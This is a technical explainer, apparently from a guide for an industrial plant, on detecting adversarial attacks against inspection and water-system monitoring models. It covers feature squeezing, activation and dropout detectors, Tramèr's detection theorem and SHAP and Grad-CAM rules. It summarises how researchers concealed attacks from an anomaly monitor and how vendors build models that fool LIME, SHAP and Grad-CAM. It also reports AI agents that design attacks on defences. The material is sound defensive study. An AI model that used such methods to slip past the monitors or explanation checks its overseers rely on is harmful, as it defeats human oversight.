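Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues published in 2018, runs the model on the original photograph and on simplified copies, for example with fewer brightness levels or a slight blur. If the outputs differ by more than a threshold, the detector raises an alert. The idea is that an attacker's change often depends on fine detail that simplifying the image removes. A part that scores 0.28 in the original photograph and 0.85 in a blurred copy would be suspicious.

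Each copy needs one more run of the model, so at 5 milliseconds a run, three copies add about 15 milliseconds. Hairline cracks are a harder problem on the inspection line because they are fine detail too. Blurring can lower a cracked part's defect score from 0.90 to 0.20, which looks like an attack. The plant could avoid these alerts by counting only copies that score higher than the original, since the line would reject the other parts anyway.

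*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) converts the published results of several detectors into a common measure, robust accuracy with detection. This is the share of images that the system labels correctly when clean and either labels correctly or rejects when altered. The published results for feature squeezing imply a score of at least 67 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

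Newer evidence suggests that simplifying inputs gives little protection once the attacker knows about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests on AI agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy under attack was 40.0 per cent when the attacker didn't know about it and 8.3 per cent when the attacker did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6 and 12.1 per cent. This is indirect evidence about feature squeezing, because the agents used the simplified image without comparing the outputs for the original and simplified versions.

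### Measuring distance from normal activations

Other detectors use the network's internal activations. The plant runs trusted photographs through the model, records their activations, and flags any new photograph whose activations are unusual for the label the model gave it.

Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each activation normally varies:

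D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

h is the list of activations for the new photograph, μ is the average list for its label, and Σ describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Suppose a network has two unrelated activations, one with a typical spread of 1 and the other with a spread of 0.1. A photograph that differs from the average only on the first, by 2, has D = 2. A photograph that differs only on the second, by 0.5, has D = 5, so it is more unusual.

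Kernel density estimation, which Feinman and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2017, compares the new photograph with individual training examples instead of an average:

density = average over s of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

The average covers all training examples s with the label the model gave x, and σ sets how close an example has to be to count. A low density means few of these examples have activations similar to those of x. Density suits a class with several distinct groups, such as parts from different suppliers, where the average for the whole class may not resemble any real part.

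Both methods need one run of the model, which the plant already performs. The Mahalanobis distance then requires a small, fixed amount of computation, while the computation for the density method grows with the size of the training set.

Carlini and Wagner tested the density detector on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. It caught their attacks on the digits when the attacker didn't know about the detector. On CIFAR-10, the altered picture had a higher density than the original 80 per cent of the time, so the detector rated most of the altered pictures as more normal than the originals.

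An attacker who knew about the detector could beat it on the digits as well, though the average change had to grow from 2.05 to 3.81 in L2 distance, and people could start to notice it. The attacker needed only a small share of the training data to estimate the density. The study predates the Mahalanobis detector, but Tramèr's theorem, discussed below, reveals a separate problem with that detector's published results.

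A plant can also train a second network to recognise attacks, as Anastasiou and colleagues did with their discriminator for Philips inspection images. Carlini and Wagner tested two such detectors on images of digits. The detectors caught about 98 per cent of attacks when the attacker didn't know about them, but none when the attacker did. To evade them, the attacker had to make changes only about 10 per cent larger.

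### Looking for disagreement

A detector can also run several versions of a model and check whether they agree. Feinman and colleagues did this with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network during each run. A clean photograph should get the same label almost every time, while an altered one may depend on a few parts of the network and change label when those are off. STRIP instead flags inputs whose outputs stay too stable.

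If pᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i, the detector computes

U = average of ‖pᵢ‖² − ‖average of pᵢ‖²

U is zero if every run gives the same result. If 29 of 30 runs give a probability of 1 that a part is good and one gives a probability of 1 that it is defective, U is 0.064. Carlini and Wagner used a threshold of 0.02 on the digits, so that one run would be enough to trigger an alert. Thirty runs take 150 milliseconds on the inspection line.

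This was the most resistant of the ten detectors they tested. It caught 96 per cent of simple attacks on the digits, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent. When they used a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, it caught 75 per cent on the digits and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. Their first attack designed to evade it failed 60 per cent of the time, but they then reformulated the attack and got past the detector.

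Separately trained models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using two of them instead of dropout. Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary networks on different halves of the digits. Attacks built on one fooled the other 98 per cent of the time, although the changes had to be more than twice as large as in an attack on a known model. The models may share fewer mistakes if the plant gives the second one different information, such as a photograph taken from another angle or under infrared light.

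### Watching for suspicious queries

A query detector looks for attackers who probe the model with trial inputs. It stores a short fingerprint of each user's recent inputs and raises an alert when a new input is a near-copy of many earlier ones. The comparison takes little compute because it needs no extra run of the model.

On the inspection line, a detector that flags near-identical inputs would flag normal production, because each photograph is nearly a copy of the one before it. It works better to compare the number of model runs with the number of parts on the belt, since the camera should send one photograph per part. If the model ran 500 times overnight while the belt was stopped, someone may have been experimenting with it.

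OWASP's *Input threats* recommends limiting each user's queries, limiting the total in case several users work together, and logging each time someone exceeds either limit. It also advises showing users less detail about the model's confidence. On the line, the policy engine needs the exact defect score, but the operator's screen could show just "pass" or "reject". A query limit isn't suitable for the water plant's monitor, which has to process every reading because an intruder could otherwise use up the limit and then attack unobserved.

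These measures slow attackers, but a patient attacker can spread queries over weeks or across several accounts. They also have no effect on an attacker who experiments elsewhere, on a stolen copy of the model or a similar one.

### Concealing an attack from a water system's monitor

Erba and colleagues provide some of the most detailed industrial evidence on evasion. They attacked monitors like the water plant's. The main one was an autoencoder that averaged the squared reconstruction error over all sensors, and then over several readings to reduce false alarms. Its threshold was the error that 99.5 per cent of normal training data stayed below.

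The researchers used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water distribution network and has 43 signals, a reading every 15 minutes, a year of normal data and 14 attacks. The other comes from the WADI test bed and has 82 signals, a reading every second, 14 days of normal data and 15 attacks. Each attack had already disturbed the pumps, valves or tanks, and the researchers tried to hide the disturbance by changing what the monitor received.

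The study compared three evasion methods. In the first, a replay, the attacker sends recorded readings from an earlier normal day. In the second, an attacker with full knowledge of the monitor adjusts the readings with the largest errors until the monitor accepts them. In the third, an attacker who knows only that the monitor uses deep learning trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal.

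| Readings the attacker can change | Method | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | Full knowledge | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Trained autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those of one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those of one controller | Full knowledge | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those of one controller | Trained autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.36 |

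Recall here is the share of attack-period readings that the monitor flagged, so the monitor missed at least about a third of them even without concealment. Its false positive rate was about 1 per cent on both datasets.

Replaying old readings is the simplest method and works best when the attacker controls every sensor, though signed timestamps would expose it. With fewer sensors, it can make the attack easier to detect. When the researchers picked individual sensors to replay on BATADAL, the monitor raised more alarms than with no concealment until the attacker controlled at least 40 of the 43 sensors. The old readings no longer matched the genuine ones from the other sensors.

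The trained autoencoder is more worrying because it needs little data and works quickly. With only 5 per cent of the normal data, about 16 hours on WADI, it still reduced recall to 0.24. It produced each set of false readings in 5 milliseconds or less. It also worked against two monitors with different network designs, so changing the type of network is unlikely to help much. The attack was less effective when the attacker could read and change only one controller's signals, leaving recall at 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

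Erba and colleagues then ran the monitor live on the WADI test bed and interfered with the test bed's equipment in five ways, for 1 to 22 minutes each. The monitor detected four of the five attacks when they were unconcealed but none when they were concealed.

The result depends on where the attacker changes the data. In this study, the controllers still received the true readings, and the attacker changed only the copies sent to the central monitor. Kravchik and colleagues consider it more realistic for an attacker to falsify a sensor reading before it reaches the controller, so that the controller and the monitor receive the same value. They cite an earlier study in which an attacker who controlled only some of the sensors found it very hard to do serious physical damage while evading a neural network.

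If the monitor regularly compares its readings with values fetched directly from the controllers over a separate connection, it can detect changes made to the readings on their way from the controllers. Signing the readings at the controller also makes such changes detectable, but neither method helps if the attacker has taken over the controller itself.

These figures come from water systems, so applying them to other models would be risky. A model that forecasts bearing failures also reads a series of sensor values, such as vibration and temperature, so an attacker could try to hide a failing bearing in a similar way. But vibration changes much faster than a tank level, and there may be fewer related signals to check it against. For visual inspection, the Philips tests don't provide comparable figures because they don't include a false positive rate.

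### Why published detection rates often collapse

Carlini and Wagner warn that many papers tested detectors only against an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists. They also consider an attacker who knows the detector's type and how its developers trained it, and one who knows every detail of it.

Even then, the tests were often too easy. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed they would when tested against a stronger attack, even though it was not designed to avoid them. One of these, a network that examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 per cent of simple attacks. Against the stronger one, it caught 81 per cent and also flagged 28 per cent of clean pictures. That rate would produce about 5,600 false alerts a day on the inspection line.

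Attackers with full knowledge of each detector got past all ten detectors. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and the other two helped only on simple images. The general method is to search for a change to the image that both fools the model and keeps the detector's score low. Most detectors compute their score from the same image as the model, using the same kind of mathematics, so an attacker can optimize the change against both at once.

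Quirks of a dataset can also make a detector look better than it is. One detector identified altered images of digits by statistical components that natural images hardly used. The difference came from the images' borders, which are almost always black in that dataset but which the attacks had lightened slightly. The detector found no such difference on CIFAR-10. A factory could make the same mistake if its camera always leaves a dark margin around the part.

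Other researchers have had similar results. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in one study in 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

Testing against an adaptive attack isn't always enough, because the attack may be poorly designed, as the first attack on the dropout detector was. A test can also allow unreasonably large changes to the input. Tramèr describes a detector that appeared to resist changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn a 3 into an 8, which no detector should be able to notice.

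A buyer should ask a vendor who designed the attack, whether that person knew about the detector, how large a change to an image they allowed, and how many clean images from a similar production line the detector flagged.

### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

Tramèr proved that the gap in difficulty between detecting a manipulated image and labelling it correctly is smaller than most researchers had assumed. Anyone with a detector that works against all changes up to size ε can use it to build a classifier that labels images correctly under all changes up to ε/2, with the same error rate.

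The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered photograph. If the detector accepts it, use the label it gives.
2. If the detector rejects it, search every image within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Use the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker changed the original photograph by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 must succeed, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 from the altered photograph and therefore at most ε from the original, so a detector that works up to ε gives it the correct label. For the same reason, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

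Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because if each of a million pixels can differ by up to four brightness levels either way, step 2 has to search 9^1,000,000 images. But the construction needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that researchers' difficulty in making classifiers robust comes mainly from too little data, and that they don't know how to overcome it with more computing power. A detector whose results imply a huge advance in classification is therefore probably worse than it looks.

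The theorem offers a quick way to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. One detector for CIFAR-10 missed up to 19 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged up to 20 per cent of clean pictures, and its model mislabelled 5 per cent. In the worst case these errors never overlap, so the results imply a classifier with 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56 per cent accuracy against attacks at half the distance. The best classifier at that distance reached only 10 per cent. The table shows the same comparison for detectors described above.

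| Detector | Images | Change allowed | Accuracy implied by the published results | Best classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | At least 67% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | At least 81% | 59% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | At least 43% | 36% |

Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed in 2021. Most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks. Where researchers could prove how well a defence worked, the results for detectors and classifiers closely matched the theorem. One proven detector reached 37 per cent for changes up to 8/255, and one proven classifier reached 39 per cent for changes up to half that size.

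The theorem doesn't prove that any particular detector is broken, and a detector can still be useful against attackers who don't know about it. The theorem also allows detection to cover changes twice as large as those classification covers. It doesn't apply to stickers, because the usual way of measuring a sticker's size doesn't satisfy the distance rule that the proof needs. It also doesn't limit a plant that collects more evidence, because the proof concerns a detector that receives only the altered input, and an eddy-current probe measures something that the attacker may not have altered.

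### AI systems that break defences

Designing an attack for a particular detector used to take an expert, which gave unusual detectors some protection. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well language models can design such attacks. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. An AI agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to produce altered images that fool the defence.

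In the first *AutoAdvExBench* results, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21 per cent of the research defences. In July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported in the conference version that a combination of agents broke 37 per cent of these defences and 87 per cent of the exercises. Success on the benchmark doesn't always mean a conclusive break, because the researchers may have used a simplified or poorly configured version of a defence. The models could also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, though giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't help it much.

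Those figures are more than a year old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) used language models to choose, combine and tune attacks on detectors of faked images. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that, without human involvement, invented new algorithms for attacking language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Neither study involved an industrial model, but a plant should no longer assume that an attacker lacks the skill to adapt to its detector, especially if the detector's code is public.

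### What holds back a real attacker

The strongest attacks on run-time detection assume that the attacker has considerable knowledge and control. An attacker who has to develop the attack on a substitute model often does worse. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites research in which such attacks weakened considerably when the substitute differed from the target in its data, design or balance of classes. In *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026), a filter for manipulated images let through 19.6 per cent of attacks built on substitutes, and only 8.4 per cent also fooled the system behind it.

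These results differ greatly from Carlini and Wagner's 98 per cent, but the attackers in that study trained the same kind of network on half of the same dataset. A plant that keeps its photographs, model and thresholds private is closer to the 2026 tests. If its vendor sells the same model to fifty factories, the plant may be closer to the older result, since an attacker could buy a copy. Secrecy also does not protect against crude changes. *Old Tricks, New Models* adds that simple edits not tuned to the target can still fool a classifier, and a supplier might get the same effect with polish or a film of oil.

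Physical limits also make evasion harder. A supplier's trick has to work despite changes in light and angle, and the supplier can find out if it worked only by seeing whether the plant returns the part. The plant can add to the difficulty by photographing each part from two angles under different lights, and by sending a random share of the accepted parts to the eddy-current probe, so the supplier can't know which parts it will test.

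The plant can also make the model itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, the training software repeatedly looks for the change within ε that does most damage to the current model and then adjusts the parameters to withstand it:

minimise over θ the average of: the largest error for any ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In 2021, Tramèr called this the only experimentally tested defence that had held up over time. On CIFAR-10, the best such model then labelled about 79 per cent of pictures correctly for any change up to 4/255, and 59 per cent for any change up to 10/255. An attacker has to make larger changes to fool such a model, and these are easier for a detector or an operator to notice.

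Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) summarises a benchmark that tested 16 models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. On the inspection line, the training would therefore have to include stickers, glare and oil as well as faint noise.

The method also doesn't suit the water plant's monitor because, as Erba and colleagues point out, the monitor is trained only on data from normal operation, which includes no labelled attacks. The plant therefore has to rely more on its invariants, its independent sensors and a separate path to the controllers' readings.

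## Using model explanations as evidence

An explanation estimates how much each feature of an input influenced the model's output. Plant staff can use it to check whether the model passed a part for a sensible reason. If a model that inspects printed logos passes a part mainly because of pixels outside the logo, someone may have put a sticker there or planted a backdoor in the model.

### How LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM work

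LIME needs only the model's outputs. It divides a photograph into patches, makes perhaps 1,000 copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's score based on which patches are visible. Copies closer to the original have more influence on the fit. A patch with a large positive weight raised the score.

SHAP also hides parts of the input, but it divides the output among them with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a reward among players who cooperate. For part j of an input with p parts, the value is

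φⱼ = sum over S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

S ranges over every set of parts that excludes j, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only those parts are visible. The second bracket is the change in output when j becomes visible too. The first bracket weights these changes so that φⱼ is their average over every order in which the parts could become visible.

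Suppose the model is checking a logo printed on part A-20417 from the earlier policy example. The photograph has two regions, the logo and everything else. Grey pixels replace any hidden region.

| Visible region | Model's probability of "good" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Logo only | 0.55 |
| Everything else only | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.97 |

With two regions, each change has a weight of one half. The logo's value is ½ × (0.55 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.97 − 0.90) = 0.06. The value for everything else is ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.97 − 0.55) = 0.41. The two values add up to 0.47, the difference between 0.97 and 0.50. The model's high confidence that the logo is good comes mostly from something outside the logo.

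Calculating Shapley values exactly for p regions takes 2ᵖ runs of the model. With 20 regions that is about a million runs, or 87 minutes at 5 milliseconds each, so SHAP software estimates the values. One version fits a weighted sum as LIME does, weighting the altered copies of the input so that the results approximate Shapley values. Another, DeepExplainer, is faster because it uses the network's internal calculations.

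Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Their later layers produce feature maps, coarse grids with high values where the network finds a certain pattern. Grad-CAM computes

αₖ = average over the grid of ∂y/∂Aₖ

heatmap = max(0, sum over k of αₖAₖ)

Aₖ is feature map k, y is the score for the class, and αₖ measures how strongly that map raises the score. If two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and values of 4 and 3 in one grid square, the heatmap there is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Computing the heatmap takes one run of the model forwards and one backwards. But the heatmap is too coarse to outline a small dot, because on a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, each square of a 12 × 12 grid is about 83 pixels wide.

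### Turning an explanation into a rule

The policy engine needs a number to compare with a limit. The inspection line could compute one like this:

1. Collect photographs with trusted labels, explain the model's output for each, and group the explanations by class.
2. Summarise each class by the average share of the explanation that falls in each region.
3. Measure how far the explanations of other trusted photographs are from their class's summary, and set a limit that nearly all of them stay below.
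4. Explain each new photograph and measure its distance from the summary for the class the model gave it.

A simple distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the new shares and the usual ones. Suppose the logo normally accounts for 75 per cent of the explanation of a good part, and everything else for 25 per cent. For A-20417, the logo accounts for 0.06/0.47, or 13 per cent, and everything else for 87 per cent. The distance is ½ × (0.62 + 0.62) = 0.62. The policy engine sent the record containing this value to review because the limit was 0.40. If some regions have negative values, the shares can be calculated from their absolute sizes.

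The photographs in step 3 must be different from those in step 2, or the limit will probably be too low. There should also be plenty of them, because if the limit is the distance that 99 per cent stay below, 1,000 photographs leave only ten above it. Engineers should recompute the summary and limit after each retraining, because a new model may use different parts of the image. They should still use photographs from before any suspected attack, so that the rule doesn't treat an attacker's sticker as normal.

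### Detection rates on attacked inputs

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used the SHAP values of the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer as a signature of each input. Each CIFAR-10 image had a signature of 640 numbers, one for each combination of 64 neurons and ten classes. They trained a second network to distinguish the signatures of attacked images from those of clean ones. It ranked a random attacked image above a random clean one about 97 per cent of the time, both on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. It did about as well on attacks left out of its training.

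Fidel and colleagues reported high recall for most attacks at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, which would mean about 1,000 false alerts a day on the inspection line. They did not test attacks designed to evade the detector, but argued that such attacks are difficult because an attacker can't easily calculate how a change to the image affects the SHAP values. This difficulty probably offers weak protection. When a class score is a weighted sum of the last activations, each neuron's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. An attacker can easily use this formula to calculate the effect of a change to the image. The SHAP signature then also adds little to the information an activation-based detector already has.

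*Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Saito and Wang, 2020) reported even higher accuracy on images: 99.81 per cent for attacks aimed at any wrong label and 99.87 per cent for attacks aimed at a particular one. As with the Philips discriminator, accuracy alone doesn't show how many false alerts to expect.

Sharma, Xue and colleagues came closer to the rule above in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025). They used network traffic from 105 connected devices, such as sensors and smart appliances. They trained an autoencoder on SHAP values from unaltered traffic, used its reconstruction error as the distance, and set the limit at the 99th percentile. Their detector flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered samples and missed 52, 0 and 96 of 10,000 altered ones in three kinds of attack. An adversarially trained detector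 flagged 265 unaltered samples and missed between 790 and 3,351 altered ones.

The attackers knew everything about the intrusion detector but did not try to fool the autoencoder as well. In Sharma and colleagues' equations, the SHAP data come only from malicious traffic, so the false positive rate of 0.45 per cent may not apply to ordinary traffic. Their table of SHAP values also gives the same figures on all 39 features for two different attacks, which looks like a mistake.

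### Finding stickers and triggers with SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses explanations to find small patches that fool a model on many different images, such as a printed sticker or a backdoor trigger. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influenced the output, cuts it out and pastes it onto 100 clean images. Such a patch should change the model's answer on most of them, but an ordinary object of the same size usually won't.

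A large region could change the answer just by covering the object underneath. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with random noise in the same place. If the model stays confident with the noise but changes its answer with the original region, the region's content caused the change. SentiNet learns the normal range of both measurements from clean images, so it needs no examples of attacks.

| Attack | Recall | False positive rate |
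|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a face-recognition model with altered parameters | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Yellow-flower trigger in a poisoned road-sign model | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Digital patch on everyday photographs | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues think the road-sign result was worse because that network's heatmaps were coarser. A false positive rate of 13.1 per cent would produce about 2,600 alerts a day on the inspection line. Taking several photographs of each part might help, because a majority vote over ten video frames removed all the errors in the banana test.

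SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds per image, which fits within the line's 4.3 seconds per part. As with STRIP, the test would have to use photographs of defective parts.

The researchers also attacked SentiNet with full knowledge of how it works. They could make a patch nearly disappear from the heatmap, but it then fooled the model less often. When they optimised patches to hide and to fool the model, the best did both only about 10 per cent of the time. A partly transparent patch covering more than 35 per cent of the image could evade detection and still fool the model in about 90 per cent of attempts. SentiNet may also miss a patch made for one particular image, so it is better suited to detecting a trigger that an attacker reuses than a mark designed for a single part.

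### Explanations on factory images and sensor data

STAR's researchers used explanations to make a model harder to fool. In *XAI enhancing cyber defence against adversarial attacks in industrial applications* (2022), Makridis, Theodoropoulos and colleagues masked images from a manufacturing task with LIME, Grad-CAM and another heatmap method, then attacked the masked images. Images masked with LIME were the most robust on the dataset they used. Because LIME is slow, they also proposed a network that predicts the masked image directly.

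CORDIS lists the robustness of LIME-masked images among the project's results, but this is not a detection rate. An intruder or supplier would normally change the image before the plant masks it, so LIME would explain the altered image. It might then keep the attacker's sticker because the sticker influenced the model.

For sensor data, explanations may be most useful after an alert. *ASTRO* (2026) used SHAP to break down the anomaly score for one confirmed attack on a water test bed. The largest contributions came from the level sensors under attack and the pumps connected to them, so an operator would have known which tank to measure by hand. One example is not enough to estimate an error rate, and a connected pump can score high even if nobody has tampered with it.

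*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) describes software that applies a modified form of SHAP to signals from a nuclear reactor to assess whether an anomaly comes from false data or another cause, such as a broken sensor. The software then uses correlations between signals to find the falsified ones. This is more useful to a plant than an alert alone, because operators can't tell from an alert whether to call maintenance or security.

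### Asking operators whether the reason makes sense

Feedback on explanations in the STARdom design could be another signal. On the inspection line, an operator who checks a passed part could see its heatmap and press "wrong reason" if the bright area is outside the logo. A rise in these reports after retraining would be a reason to look for a backdoor.

Rožanec and colleagues built an interface for such feedback and used it with LIME explanations of demand forecasts, but didn't test whether the feedback could reveal an attack.

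If 20 passed parts a day carried a trigger, the operator's 100 daily random checks would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one on any day and about a 95 per cent chance over a month. Operator feedback may therefore catch a persistent backdoor but will usually miss a single altered part. The plant could improve detection by also showing operators the parts with the largest explanation distances.

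*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) found that attackers can use explanations to guide both evasion and poisoning, so showing them more widely also adds risk. An operator may need to see the heatmap, but the supplier doesn't.

### Unstable results and slow methods

LIME can give a different explanation each time it runs because it hides random patches. Suppose repeated distances for one photograph vary by about 0.05 around an average of 0.39. Some will be above the limit of 0.40 and others below it, although the part has not changed. Averaging four runs halves the variation but takes four times as long, about 20 seconds on the line. Fixing the random choices makes the result repeatable, though not necessarily more accurate. Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it makes no random choices.

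Software settings can greatly affect how well an explanation-based detector works. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) retested AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition. AmI strengthens the neurons linked to features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and raises an alert if the model's answer changes. Its developers had reported detection rates of 85 to 98 per cent. Ma and Ye measured 19 to 66 per cent with the default settings, and matched the original figures only by adjusting one setting for each type of attack. Results also varied with the operating system and the machine-learning software.

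The original test contained no clean images, so it couldn't measure false alarms. In a further test, Ma and Ye found a setting that caught every successful attack, but it also flagged 92 per cent of the images that the model still labelled correctly. A plant should therefore test an explanation rule on the hardware and software that the line will use, and repeat the test after every update.

Grad-CAM is fast enough to run on every part. LIME, and SHAP with many regions, are slower, so they are easier to use on a sample, on parts that another detector has flagged, or on training data overnight.

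### Manipulating the explanation

Attackers can also target the explanation itself. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) separates attacks that change the data from those that change the model. A supplier or an intruder can change an input, while changing the model requires a dishonest vendor, access to the model file, or poisoned training data.

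Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that barely visible changes to an image can produce almost any explanation while the model's output stays about the same. In one example, the heatmap spelled out that the explanation was manipulated. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, changed explanations in a single step without access to the model's internals. An attacker could use these methods to make harmless parts trigger explanation-based alerts until operators stop taking the alerts seriously.

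To evade the rule, the attacker must make the model produce a wrong output with a normal explanation. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes attacks that do this, and suggests they work because an explanation only partly describes how the model reached its output. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports a high success rate even without access to the model's parameters. The heatmaps for attacked and clean images were hard to tell apart.

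A dishonest vendor can also design a model to mislead explanation tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that made racially biased decisions on real data but whose explanations looked innocent. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of an input, which often look unlike real inputs. The model can detect these copies and switch to harmless behaviour, so the explanation describes decisions that the model never makes in use. *SHLIME* (2025) points out that this method assumes an inspector who can only query the model. A plant that trains its own model is much less exposed.

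Grad-CAM doesn't use altered copies, but its heatmaps can still be misleading. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes models trained to move the heatmap to meaningless areas, such as the image border, without losing accuracy. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes a trigger that changes both the prediction and the heatmap, so the heatmap might not reveal the blue dot's effect.

Plants have some defences. Dombrowski and colleagues derived a limit on how far an attacker can manipulate an explanation, and proposed ways to make explanations more robust. *DiffGradCAM* presents a version of Grad-CAM that is much more resistant to models trained to mislead it. To counter Slack and colleagues' trick, a plant could fill hidden patches with patches from the same position in other real photographs, which should make the altered copies harder to recognise. None of these defences guarantees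 safety from an attacker who adapts to them.

The SentiNet results seem more encouraging because the attacker could change only a small area. Chou and colleagues could produce a false heatmap by changing the whole image, but not by changing only a patch elsewhere in it. Explanations are therefore better evidence of an attack when the attacker is limited to a sticker than when an intruder can edit every pixel.

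### When an explanation adds to the model's score

SHAP values always add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline, so their total gives no information beyond the output itself. Any new information is in how the values are divided among the regions of the image, which is useful only if the plant's staff know which regions should matter. They know this for a printed logo, but not for scratches that can appear anywhere.

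An explanation also can't reveal a crack that a supplier has hidden under paint. If the paint looks like clean metal, the model will pass the part for the same reasons it passes a good one.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, compared explanations with the model's confidence on images of industrial surface defects. The model had missed 19 of 110 defective items and correctly passed 887 sound ones. The misses were ordinary errors, not the result of attacks. The researchers compared a Grad-CAM heatmap for each class with one from FullGrad, a method that highlights nearly the same areas whichever class it explains. They flagged an item if its FullGrad heatmap overlapped much more with Grad-CAM's "defect" heatmap than with its "no defect" one.

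| Check on items the model passed | Missed defects found | Sound items flagged | Share of alerts that were real defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.95 | 2 of 19 | 13 | 13% |
| Heatmap comparison | 10 of 19 | 64 | 14% |
| Heatmap comparison after exaggerating possible defects | 17 of 19 | 468 | 4% |

Dong and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that confidence can't reveal whether the model has made a mistake. The heatmaps found five times as many missed defects as confidence did, but they also raised about five times as many alerts, and almost the same share of those alerts were real. A higher confidence limit might have found just as many defects. On the inspection line, the heatmap comparison would flag about 1,400 sound parts a day, far more than the operator can check.

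A fairer test gives both methods the same number of alerts. Engineers could take a day's passed parts, pick the 200 with the lowest confidence and the 200 with the largest explanation distance, and have an inspector check them all without knowing which group each part came from. They should repeat this with stickers on some defective parts, because an attack can leave the model's confidence high. If explanation distance reveals errors that the confidence score missed, it belongs in the record sent to the policy engine. If both groups contain mostly the same errors, the plant can skip the explanations to save computing time.

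## Setting thresholds, combining signals and responding

The inspection line can now attach several detector scores to each photograph. Engineers must choose the score at which each detector raises an alert and decide how the plant responds to an alert. Both decisions depend on how rare attacks are, how many alerts people can check, and how good the detectors are.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an attacker alters 2 of the line's 20,000 photographs a day. A detector with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate catches 1.9 of them on average. It also flags 1 per cent of the 19,998 harmless photographs, which is about 200. Only 1.9 of the 202 alerts are real, so the precision is just under 1 per cent.

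The general formula is

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of records that an attacker has altered (the base rate), R is the recall and F is the false positive rate.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. In his example, a small network logs a million records a day, including two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. At that false positive rate, catching only 70 per cent of intrusions would lower its precision from 66 to 58 per cent. The false positive rate matters much more than recall because nearly all the records are harmless.

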